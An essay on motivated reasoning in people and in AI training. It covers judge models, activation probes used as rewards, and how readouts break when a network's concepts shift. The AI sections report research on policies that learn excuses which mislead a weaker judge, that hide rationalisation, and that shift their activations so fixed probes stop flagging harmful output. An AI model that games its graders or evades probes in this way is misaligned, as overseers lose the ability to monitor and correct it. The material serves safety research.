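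A plantation overseer might hear an enslaved man cry out after a beating. The overseer would lose his job if he helped. Instead, he could tell himself that the man is dangerous, or that people like him don't feel pain as others do. He would still hear the cries just as clearly, but he would no longer count the man among the people whose pain matters.

The belief-choice model covers this case with one sign changed. Let *q* now be how far the overseer regards the man as someone whose pain matters, and let each unit of *q* cause the overseer *v* in discomfort. Then *q* = *p* − *v*/*c*. If *p* is 0.9, *v* is 1 and *c* is 2, the overseer's regard falls to 0.4. In this model, stronger sympathy makes *v* larger, so it gives the overseer a stronger motive both to help the man and to dehumanise him. Which he does will depend largely on how much he would have to give up to help.

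Two of the usual checks on wishful thinking are weak for the overseer. In *Optimal Expectations*, beliefs become less rational when errors do little harm to the person who makes them, and the enslaved man suffers for the overseer's error. The overseer also needs a plausible excuse, but in a slave-owning society his neighbours will have many to offer.

Byrnes thinks all of these evasions happen in practice, though he supports his account with everyday observation rather than experiments. He is puzzled about why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend when looking away is so easy. He suggests that people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion, that anxiety pulls their attention back to the problem, and that love or a wish for company keeps them close. These motives can make looking away less comfortable, but they don't make a person reason better about whose pain matters.

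## When AI judges and internal readouts are keyed to concepts

When developers reward an AI system for being "honest" or penalise it for being "harmful", they often have a separate judge model decide, which the policy can influence only through what it writes. This differs from the overseer's case, because he only had to persuade himself. Developers can also detect the concept inside a network with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, and use the probe's output as the reward. If the probe reads the policy's own network, the policy can raise its reward by changing its internal activity, which is closer to what the overseer did.

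### Judging conduct against a written rule

To build a concept-keyed judge, a developer writes down what the concept requires, gives a language model this text and a record of the policy's behavior, and asks for a verdict or score. When the text is a list of principles, developers often call it a constitution.

Suppose an assistant tells a customer that a heater passed every safety test, although the test report in its files records a failure. A judge that reads both the statement and the report can catch this lie, but a list of suspicious phrases would miss it because the wording is ordinary.

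But a judge that can follow reasons will also respond to them. If the assistant truthfully adds that the failed test concerned a different heater, the judge should change its verdict. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies language models as legal decision-makers, notes that a good judge must sometimes yield to a compelling argument but not always side with the most convincing advocate. To find out whether a judge is too easily persuaded, researchers therefore have to change how a case is presented while keeping its facts the same.

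### The same quarrel told differently

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) studied how language models judge everyday conflicts when the descriptions are rewritten. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. One language model rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four others, released in 2024 and 2025, judged who was at fault. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and thought all of them preserved the original conflict.

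Small edits, such as removing a sentence or altering the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is within the range of noise, since the models gave a different verdict 4–13% of the time when they judged an identical post again. Point-of-view edits changed 24.3% of verdicts. These edits either told the story in the third person or kept the first person but dropped the forum's own language.

The retelling may have changed more than the style. A model that recognises the forum may apply the forum's standards, and a third-person account may seem to come from a neutral witness. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models use the narrative perspective as a clue to the social context. Verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases, especially those where the model had originally blamed nobody.

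Openly pleading innocence, with a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", often backfired on the narrator. Narrators also got more blame if they added that most people they had talked to thought they had overreacted, or that they had reacted this way before. Having reacted this way before is arguably a new fact about the narrator, so the extra blame in that case may partly reflect good judgement.

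How the researchers asked for a verdict affected the result more than any change to the story did. Prompts that asked for a verdict in a fixed format, but differed in details such as whether the explanation came first, produced the same verdict in only 67.6% of cases. The sample for this test had equal numbers of cases from each of four verdict categories, so it probably included more close calls than the forum does.

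Judges can be more consistent on narrower questions. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge read conversations and decided whether a model ended up agreeing, disagreeing or neutral on a topic. When the researchers reworded the judge's instructions and told it to give its evidence before its verdict, it reached the same verdict in 275 of 299 conversations, and the 24 changes looked like noise. Identifying the opinion someone expressed is presumably easier than deciding who was in the wrong.

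Emotional appeals had mixed effects on simulated jurors in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026). A statement could help or hurt the defendant, and the jurors' early impressions tended to last.

Neither the moral judgements nor the simulated trials involved training a policy against the judge. The 24.3% therefore measures how often a retelling changes a verdict. A policy trained to change verdicts in its own favour might do so more or less often.

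### Training a policy to make excuses

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded a small model for a different behavior in each of five settings: complying with harmful requests, recommending safe options, recommending risky options, recommending immediate rewards, and recommending larger, later rewards. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. After each round of training, the researchers tested it on about 60 new questions per setting, with a constitution in the prompt that demanded the opposite of the rewarded behavior.

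Over ten rounds, the model followed the constitution less and less in all five settings. It also wrote more reasoning that made its answers look compliant. In one case, the constitution called for the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate reward and argued, "I may not even need it in a year". In another, it reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism.

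The excuses could support either conclusion. The version trained to recommend safe options found support for them in a constitution that favoured risk, and the version trained to recommend risky options found support for those in a constitution that favoured safety. Both versions started from the same model and faced the same kind of question, so it seems that the rewards determined the conclusion and each version fitted its reasoning to it.

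A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers rated 50 answers from one setting by hand, and 46 of those ratings were within a point of the model's.

Howe and Carroll then tested how the excuses affected a judge. They showed the constitution, the reasoning and the answer to a copy of the small model from before the training, and asked whether the answer fitted the spirit of the constitution. As a control, they showed it only the constitution and the answer. In all five settings, the number of violations that the judge caught without the reasoning but approved with it rose during training.

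Part of this rise may have occurred because the policy broke the constitution more often as training went on, which gave the judge more violations to miss. The count also leaves out any cases in which the reasoning helped the judge. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the judge, the reasoning misled it in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases, no matter how long the policy had trained. A better judge therefore seems to remove most of the problem, at least when it is much more capable than the policy. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary.

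### Changed verdicts and late excuses

The reasoning changed the small judge's verdict, since it was the only difference between the two conditions. But training had already made one answer likely for the policy, so the reasoning may only have justified that answer rather than led the policy to it.

The prompts encouraged this by having the policy state the answer it thought was right before it worked through the constitution. Howe and Carroll also tried simply telling it to follow the constitution. It obeyed more often, but in most settings it still became less obedient and made more excuses as training went on.

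In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. The models sometimes switched to that option and wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the hint. Probes that read a model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning could predict these cases as well as a language model that read all of the reasoning, and probes that read the activity afterwards did better than the language model.

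This suggests much of the bias is there from the start. It doesn't prove that the answer was already settled, because a model might lean towards the hint at first and still sometimes reason its way to a different answer.

An excuse also doesn't have to be a lie. Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, which misreports how the model reached its answer. A model could reason in a biased way and still report every step accurately, just as the woman could honestly describe the letters she had chosen to reread. A judge that looked only for concealment would miss the bias.

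### Graders that don't see the reasoning

Developers can also keep the reasoning away from the judge. OpenAI's guidelines, published on 29 September 2026, recommend that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, during reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the purpose is to prevent models from evading monitoring of this reasoning.

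If a grader penalised a policy for writing "I will cheat", the policy could learn to cheat without writing it. The reasoning would then look better and be less useful to anyone checking for misconduct. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly notes that a model is easier to monitor if it states its intention to cheat than if it doesn't.

OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders read the reasoning of recent models during some of their training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that the accident had not damaged monitoring. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the current scale does not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor.

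Hiding the reasoning would also have protected Howe and Carroll's small judge from the excuses, although OpenAI gives a different reason for hiding it. The policy could still put its excuses in the answer, which the grader has to read.

### Reading a concept from inside a network

As a network processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If *h* is the list of activations, the score is

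*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that *z* is positive for examples of, say, dishonesty and negative for examples of honesty.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes one way to get the examples, using 306 pairs that are each built around a true statement such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France." One half of each pair instructs the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other half instructs it to pretend to be a dishonest one. The statement is the same in both halves, so the probe can't use its wording to tell them apart. But the probe may learn to detect an intention to deceive instead of falsehood, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes that probes of this type do detect intent.

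An ordinary reward model also computes its score by applying a single set of weights to a network's activations, as *reward-lens* (2026) explains. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) argues that the advantage of a probe is its simplicity. A probe uses concepts the network has already learned and has far fewer ways to fit limited data than a large reward model, which could fit the same data in ways that give bad scores on unfamiliar answers. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) offers a compromise in which the reward model first separates its activations into features people can interpret, so that developers can adjust the weight of each one.

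Prasad and colleagues used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model makes up. A stronger model with web search first checked claims in a 12-billion-parameter model's answers, and probes learned to reproduce the stronger model's verdicts from activations. When a probe flagged a claim during training, the policy had to keep, retract or correct it. Another probe then scored the retraction or correction, and a language model checked that it was readable and on topic.

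The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the policy making fewer false claims. The other 48 came from inserting corrections into answers as the model wrote them. The corrections themselves accounted for 13 points, and their effect on the accuracy of the rest of the answer accounted for 35. The policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply learned to say less.

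Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the stronger model with web search. When the researchers used the probes to pick the best of 256 corrections, the success rate was nearly 15 points higher than when the same model graded the corrections from 1 to 10. The model's activations evidently contained information about the quality of a correction that its grades didn't reflect. One weakness of the study is that the stronger model supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so its errors could have affected both, though the researchers also checked results by hand.

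### Changing the conduct or changing the reading

If a probe reads the policy's own activations, training can lower the dishonesty score either by making the policy more honest or by changing the activations so that the probe no longer detects its lies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has only two activations, which are (2, 0) for harmful text and (−2, 0) for harmless text. A probe whose score *z* is the first activation separates the two kinds of text perfectly. If training penalises the policy by max(0, 1 + *z*), the penalty is 3 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text. Training can reduce the penalty to zero by stopping the policy from writing harmful text, or by changing the network so that harmful text produces (−2, 3). In the second case, the later layers can still use the second activation to write the same text.

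Researchers can respond by refitting the probe. A new probe with *z* equal to the second activation minus 1.5 gives harmful text a score of 1.5 and harmless text −1.5, so the penalty for harmful text returns to 2.5. If they keep refitting, the policy has to keep encoding the distinction somewhere new, and it may be easier to change what it writes.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared fixed probes with probes updated after every training step, using the same penalty for both. One of the models was a version of Llama 3 8B that researchers had altered so that it no longer tended to refuse harmful requests. With fixed probes, the model's activations moved to the side the probes classified as harmless, but its harmful behaviour persisted. Updating the probes made its answers much less harmful. The researchers also kept the model close to its original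 behaviour on ordinary requests, and the versions they selected retained at least 95% of its performance on standard tests.

The less harmful model rarely refused, though. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it explained that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. This resembles the wife who decides that her husband's letters don't count as betrayal. The answer was harmless, so the low harmfulness score was correct, but this result doesn't show whether the model learned to avoid harm or to misread requests.

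The same method made another model, Qwen3-14B, more honest. The researchers tested whether its answers under pressure contradicted what it otherwise said it believed. When a user asked for an article claiming that *Tyrannosaurus rex* was a hoax, the model wrote it before training but afterwards replied that the animal had been real. Another language model judged its honesty, so this result depends partly on a judge keyed to a concept. After both kinds of training with updated probes, a newly fitted probe could detect the unwanted property about as well as before, which suggests that the models had not hidden it.

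Fixed probes don't always fail. Prasad and colleagues never updated theirs during training, but ran them on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text. The policy could therefore change the reading only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own activations. When the researchers later ran the same reward probes on the trained policy, the probes worked just as well. A crafted text could still fool them, as it could other separate scorers. Prasad and colleagues think that learning to correct mistakes was easier for their policy than evading the probes, and they warn that this might change with further training.

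How the score is used in training may matter too. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used probes to make models less toxic. When probes decided which answers the model should learn to prefer, probes not used in training stayed accurate, and were much more accurate than after the same kind of training with an ordinary text classifier. Using probes in supervised fine-tuning showed no such advantage. There, training can calculate how to adjust each activation to lower the score, so the model can learn to evade the probe directly. The policy doesn't get that information when the score is used only to choose between finished answers. Newly fitted probes could detect toxicity after either kind of training, so the information was still in the network.

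A readout can also fail when nobody has trained the policy against it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes fitted only on examples where a model complied with its instructions failed almost completely on a policy trained through rewards to answer falsely. Probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive examples worked perfectly on the same policy. The policy's network still represented the truth, but the first set of probes had not been fitted on any examples of how it did so when the model was lying.

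## What happens when the agent's concepts change

A woman may have a single concept of being loved at twenty and distinguish two kinds by forty. Her old readout may then no longer fit, even though she has not faked anything or fooled herself. This kind of change is called an ontology shift, because an ontology is the set of categories a mind uses to describe the world.

### A fixed readout and a turning concept

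Suppose *z*, the activity in her world model, is a list of numbers, and being loved adds a pattern of length 1 to it, in a certain direction. Her value signal is *w* · *z*, where the weights *w* also have length 1. If *w* points in the same direction as the pattern, being loved raises the signal by 1. If further learning turns the pattern by an angle θ and leaves *w* alone, being loved raises the signal by only cos θ. With two numbers in the list and *w* = (1, 0), this gives:

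| Turn (degrees) | Pattern for "being loved" | Strength the signal keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 100% |
| 30 | (0.87, 0.5) | 87% |
| 60 | (0.5, 0.87) | 50% |
| 90 | (0, 1) | 0% |
| 120 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −50% |

The pattern's length doesn't change, and the rest of her world model can learn to use it in its new position. At 60 degrees she would still know she was loved, but the feeling would be half as strong. At 120 degrees, affection would make her feel worse.

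A weaker signal can also change what she does. In the earlier example, tending a friendship scored 8 − 3 = 5, and doing nothing would have scored 3, because she was 30% sure of being loved anyway. If the signal keeps a fraction *c* of its strength, these scores become 8*c* − 3 and 3*c*, so tending the friendship scores higher only while *c* is above 0.6. She would stop seeing her friend once the pattern had turned by about 53 degrees. Meanwhile, the pattern for another concept, such as being envied, might turn towards *w*, and she would start trying to be envied instead.

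Representations can also shift without rotating. When the fixed probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* stopped flagging harmful text, the activations for harmful and harmless text had moved in the same direction, so a new probe could still separate the two. A uniform shift like this would not affect a signal that only ranked options, but it would make one with a fixed threshold for "safe" unreliable.

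Further training can make a probe stop working even when nothing rewards the model for evading it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information they had read was still there, and a linear map with a constant shift restored the probes in all nine cases tested. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, and the rest required stretching or mixing some directions. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that more than 96% of squared drift came from changes in the activations' direction rather than their length. The two results are compatible because individual activations can turn by different amounts, which no single rotation can undo.

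### De Blanc's corridor

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposed a way to carry an agent's values from an old model of the world to a new one. The agents use models with a finite number of hidden states. When an agent takes an action *x*, the model moves from its previous state to a new one, with probabilities given by the matrix *T*ˣ for that action. The agent then receives a sensation, with probabilities that depend on the new state and are given by a matrix *A*.

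The agent's values are a function *U* that gives a number to each state of the old model, O₀. To value a state of the new model, O₁, the agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones. The translation can be uncertain, so φ gives a probability for each old state, and the new state's value is the average of the old states' values, weighted by those probabilities.

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Good maps should let either model simulate the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into old ones, predict the result of an action there, translate the prediction back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The maps should also preserve predictions about sensations. De Blanc therefore chooses the pair that makes these mismatches as small as possible in total:

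- between *T*₁ˣ and φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ, for every action *x*
- between *T*₀ˣ and φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹, for every action *x*
- between *A*₁ and *A*₀φ
- between *A*₀ and *A*₁φ⁻¹

He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks it should still go to the right end, though one could argue, with some stretching, for the fourth cell from the left, which is as far from the left end as the old goal was.

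His program started from random guesses and improved them step by step. It got stuck at several different answers, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

| New cell | Old cells it translates to | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the right end, as intuition suggests. De Blanc also observes that translating a state from one model to the other and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, but the new middle cell maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.28, and to each of its neighbours with a probability of about 0.36.

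The ends translate well because each has its own sensation in both models. The cells in between look alike, so the agent can tell them apart only by their distance from an end. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old cell 2, the map would have valued the new cell 2 at 1 and the middle cell at about 0.5. It is much harder to judge whether those values are right. No single sensation marks being loved, so it resembles the middle of the corridor more than the ends.

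De Blanc considers defining the agent's goal entirely in terms of its sensations, which would avoid the problem because the set of possible sensations stays the same when the model changes. He rejects this because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes designers want in the world, and the agent may manipulate it. A signal keyed to sensory cues depends only on what the agent senses, so ontology shifts don't affect it but faked cues can trigger it.

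He calls his method ad hoc. It covers only finite-state models, needs too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions never change. He leaves open how to handle continuous models or models with time steps of different lengths. He also suggests it might be better to use a single model, give values to only some of its states, and let the agent generalise to the rest.

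### Refined, split, merged or empty

The corridor became a little more detailed, but concepts can change in other ways, and each has a different effect on the readout.

A concept is refined when its boundary moves but its core stays the same. The woman might learn that some people show affection by fixing things rather than by talking, so she now counts her gruff uncle as loving her. She still classifies almost every old case the same way, and a readout that follows the concept becomes more accurate.

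A concept splits when she starts to distinguish patient care from anxious attention. In de Blanc's scheme, both new concepts would translate to the old one, so both would inherit its full value, and a jealous husband would score as highly as a patient one. This preserves her old values exactly, but perhaps she should now value only the patient care, and we can't tell from the structure of the two models whether she should.

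Two concepts merge when she decides that the distinction between them was never real. Suppose she comes to believe that affection at home and praise at work are both just signs that people find her useful. If she valued affection at 10 and praise at 0, and the new concept translates to each with equal probability, its value is 5. Her family's affection has lost half its value and her manager's praise has risen from 0 to 5, although neither the affection nor the praise has changed.

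Finally, an agent may find that one of its concepts refers to nothing. A child who feels safe because her guardian angel loves her may grow up to think there are no angels. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that is supposed to keep part of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms. De Blanc's method would still return the best available map, however bad, so an agent that relied on it would need another rule for rejecting a poor fit.

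Temperature itself may survive such a change better than the atoms do. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's concept is guaranteed to be a function of another agent's concepts. They imagine two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them differently. The first agent's concept must meet two conditions:

- Once the agent knows the concept's value, one part of the observations gives no further information about the others.
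- Each part is enough on its own to determine the concept's value.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies both conditions for widely separated regions, because every region has the same temperature and their details are otherwise unrelated. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the second agent's concepts also meet the first condition, these conditions guarantee a translation, and that no weaker conditions would. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

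One letter from a friend is too little to determine whether he loves her, so being loved fails the second condition when the letters are taken singly. It may do better over large batches of letters. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a biased coin flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Unless the bias is very slight, the same side will almost certainly come up more often in both batches. Similarly, "he is usually warm to me" may survive a change of concepts that "he was a little cooler this week" does not. But the theorem requires the old and new models to agree about the observations, and people often change their concepts because their predictions were wrong. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find it and move the readout.

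### Which shifts do the most damage

The shift that looks worst is not necessarily the most dangerous. One informal ranking, made with powerful AI systems in mind, rates a shift as harmless and very unlikely if it leaves the agent unable to understand the world, because shifts usually come from the agent's own observations and reasoning. The danger is also supposed to be low if the shift scrambles the agent's values so badly that its actions can't affect how well they are satisfied. Scrambled values that the agent can still act to satisfy are very dangerous, though they may be bizarre enough for people to notice.

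The ranking rates values that resemble the old ones with a lot of noise added as the most dangerous, because they could cause just as much harm and would be harder to detect. A little noise is somewhat less dangerous, since some built-in precautions might survive. As critics pointed out, the low danger rating for values the agent can't affect is doubtful. The agent might gather resources in case it had overlooked some way to influence them, or some subsystem might keep acting without direction. The point about detection holds up better. A woman whose signal rose at the sight of traffic lights would realize something was wrong and see a doctor, but if it rose in response to jealousy, she might not notice the error and might marry a jealous partner.

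A more basic objection is that an agent need never abandon the ontology its values are written in. If its values and initial assumptions use the same categories, it will explain every new observation in those categories or become increasingly confused. Its values will then always apply, although they may no longer match the world in the way its designers intended. De Blanc's agent has a problem only because it replaces one model with another.

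The objection is sound for an agent of that design. A neural network has no protected set of original categories, because the training that teaches it new things also changes the patterns that represent the old ones. People can keep an outdated concept for some purposes, such as talking about sunrise, but they don't seem able to keep a complete copy of how they saw the world at twenty. Even if an agent could keep such a copy, its value signal would depend on a model the agent no longer used for prediction, and the signal could become steadily less accurate without any error in the readout.

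### How far concepts move in practice

Researchers can measure the angle between the direction that represents a concept before further training and the direction that represents it afterward. They usually report the cosine of this angle, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For language models, the first stage of training produces a base model, and the later stages are called post-training.

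*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measured the direction for "this is a test" in two sizes of the Olmo model. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) did the same for the use of analogies and reported the best match between any two layers. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) measured the direction for truth in models with emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely.

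| Concept and change | Cosine | Angle (degrees) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Being tested, between stages of post-training | at least 0.998 | at most 4 | *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* |
| Being tested, base to post-trained, larger Olmo | 0.83 | 34 | *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* |
| Being tested, base to post-trained, smaller Olmo | 0.72 | 44 | *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* |
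| Analogy, base to post-trained, Qwen models | above 0.93 | below 22 | *From Geometry to Behavior* |
| Analogy, base to post-trained, Gemma models | below 0.66 | above 48 | *From Geometry to Behavior* |
| Truth, after emergent misalignment, Qwen 3 8B | 0.49 | 61 | *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* |
| Truth, after emergent misalignment, Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.35 | 70 | *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* |

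*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary post-training changed the truth direction very little. It changed the direction for refusing harmful requests more, and the base model's version of that direction worked poorly in the post-trained model. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that old probes for authorship kept working where a model was reading a text, but did less well where it was forming its answer.

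You can't tell from an angle how badly an old readout will perform, because a network may represent a concept in several directions. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured performance directly by fitting probes on two models, freezing the probes, and testing them after 12 kinds of update. He measured the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

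Storing the model's weights with less precision caused big drops in probe performance in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning caused them in 43% to 54% of cases and left about one probe in seven below 0.70, which Duan considered unusable. The frequency of big drops also depended on the concept. They occurred in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, and only 8% for the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow, superficial feature that fine-tuning displaces easily, but some of his fine-tuning also taught the models to handle such information differently.

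Separately trained models can have surprisingly similar internal representations. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted a linear map between pairs of models on neutral text and used it to transfer probes for truthfulness and sentiment, which kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) similarly steered an 8-billion-parameter model with directions taken from smaller ones. Drift in an agent's concepts therefore often looks like a change of coordinates that someone with access to both versions could reverse.

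### Freezing the readout or letting it relearn

A frozen readout works if neither the thing it detects nor the agent's way of representing it changes much, as may be true of a gosling that imprints on its mother. In an agent that keeps learning, a frozen readout becomes inaccurate as the agent's representations change. Updating the readout requires a supervisor to label which cases count as love, and the agent may be able to influence that supervisor.

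Duan's repair avoids this by using the old model as the reference. He ran the same prompts through the old and updated models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 stale cases in his test without any labelled examples. The repair failed when he shuffled the pairs so that the map matched activations from different prompts. In a smaller check, retraining with labels recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

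The updated probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* rotated by up to about 90 degrees as they followed the model's representation of harm. This was safe because each update used the same labelled examples as the first fit, so the model being trained could not affect which examples counted as harmful.

The woman has neither a copy of her younger brain nor a set of labelled examples. She might retrain her readout on her own confident judgements, treating every case where she was 95% sure of being loved as certain. This could keep the readout attached to love as her concepts changed, or gradually attach it to something else. If each round turned it 5 degrees towards whatever felt good, she would lose only 0.4% of the signal in the first round and probably notice nothing. After 18 rounds the readout would be at right angles to the correct direction and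 would pick up none of the signal.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) classifies such processes by how much control the agent has over what it learns to value. In a riggable process, the agent can push the result in a direction it prefers, as the woman could by asking only flatterers what love is. In an unriggable process, the agent can't shift the result on average, but it may still influence it, as she could by replacing an honest inquiry with a coin toss that had the same odds. In an uninfluenceable process, the result depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so learning what to value resembles learning any other fact. The paper offers a way to make any process uninfluenceable by using what the agent would have learned under a fixed policy instead of its own. This requires a good estimate of what would have happened, and for a person, that estimate would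 be another belief that her wishes could distort.

### Telling revision from rationalisation

Suppose the woman says that she used to have a childish idea of love and now understands that a husband who never speaks to her may love her deeply. Her concept would change and her signal would rise whether she had learned something or talked herself into it, so a friend who wants to know which happened has to look at how she revises the concept on other occasions.

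The most direct test is whether her revisions also lower the signal when the evidence is unwelcome. If she accepts that silence can express love, she should also accept that constant talk can hide a lack of it, and feel less sure of some talkative friends. She should also apply the new concept to her sister's silent husband.

The friend has to look at the average change in the signal, because counting how often it goes up can mislead. Suppose she is 70% sure that she is loved and is about to get strong evidence. Reasoning honestly, she might rise to 90% with probability 0.75 and fall to 10% with probability 0.25. The rises would be three times as common as the falls but only a third as large, so the average change would be zero. If bad news lowered her only to 40%, the average change would be +7.5 points, which would become noticeable over many occasions.

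*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related idea to language models by measuring how well a model's earlier belief predicts the change in that belief after the model reasons or sees evidence. An honest reasoner's changes should be unpredictable, so if strong beliefs tend to get stronger, the model is becoming entrenched. To detect wishful thinking, an observer should also check the average change, because a bias that raised every belief equally would leave the score at zero. Both checks assume that the question stays the same. If the meaning of "loved" has changed, the friend must first ask her to judge a fixed set of old cases by both definitions, or a change of meaning will look like a change of belief.

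A new concept should also improve predictions that have nothing to do with how she feels. If she is right to separate patient care from anxious attention, the distinction should help her predict who will look after her when she is ill and who will be angry when she travels alone. A rationalisation may explain the past just as well, but there is no particular reason to expect it to predict the future better.

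With an AI system, researchers can separate a change in the readout from a change in what it measures. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* checked its results by scoring the misaligned models' activations with both the original model's truth probe and a new one. Keeping the original probe fixed shows whether the activations moved along its direction, without the result being affected by a change in the probe itself.

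Researchers could copy the system before it revises its concept. One copy would learn from the new evidence with its value signal connected as usual, another with the signal disconnected, and a third with it reversed. If all three drew the concept's new boundary in the same place, the evidence probably caused the revision. If the boundary changed with the signal, as a model's excuses did when Howe and Carroll trained it towards opposite recommendations, the revision would be a rationalisation. Each copy would need several runs, since training varies by chance, and the comparison would miss any bias already in the evidence the system had chosen to collect.

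## Learned readouts trained by innate cues

Innate cue detectors could supply the labels needed to keep training a readout as an agent's concepts change. A detector for faces or spiders is crude, but the agent can't change the detector's output by reasoning. Steven Byrnes, who proposed the sympathy drive discussed earlier, has developed this design furthest. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, revised in May 2026, applies it to the human brain.

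### Concepts without labels

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts with random connections and builds all its concepts during the person's life. Byrnes writes in *Two subsystems*, from his introductory series on brain-like AI, that it makes up more than 90% of the brain. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good.

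The two are hard to connect. Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute. You might feel very differently if he had said that Fang does, but your brain represents both pieces of news with unlabelled patterns made from much the same kinds of data. Genes can't wire the pattern for Xiu to an innate reaction, because the pattern doesn't exist until you have heard of her. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. The woman's concept of being loved raises the same problem, since she also had to learn it.

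His solution starts with innate detectors. He thinks a circuit in or near the superior colliculus, a visual area of the brainstem, responds to simple patterns of blobs and motion typical of a skittering spider. The circuit triggers physiological arousal, including a faster heartbeat, but it also fires at some centipedes and misses some spiders that sit still. Other innate detectors respond to human faces and voices.

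People also get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them, which a detector for moving blobs can't explain. Byrnes therefore adds short-term predictors, which receive activity from the world model and learn to predict what an innate circuit will do a fraction of a second later. A short-term predictor is a readout of the agent's concepts, like g(*z*), but its supervisor is an innate response to sensory input, like f(*o*).

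### The spider and the daydream

Byrnes describes the predictor in words, but a standard learning rule expresses the idea:

(change in *w*) = η · *a* · (*y* − ŷ) · *z*.

Here *z* is how active a concept is, *w* is the strength of its connection to the predictor, and ŷ = *wz* is the prediction. *y* is the innate response, η is the learning rate, and *a* is an attention gate that allows learning when it is 1 and prevents it when it is 0.

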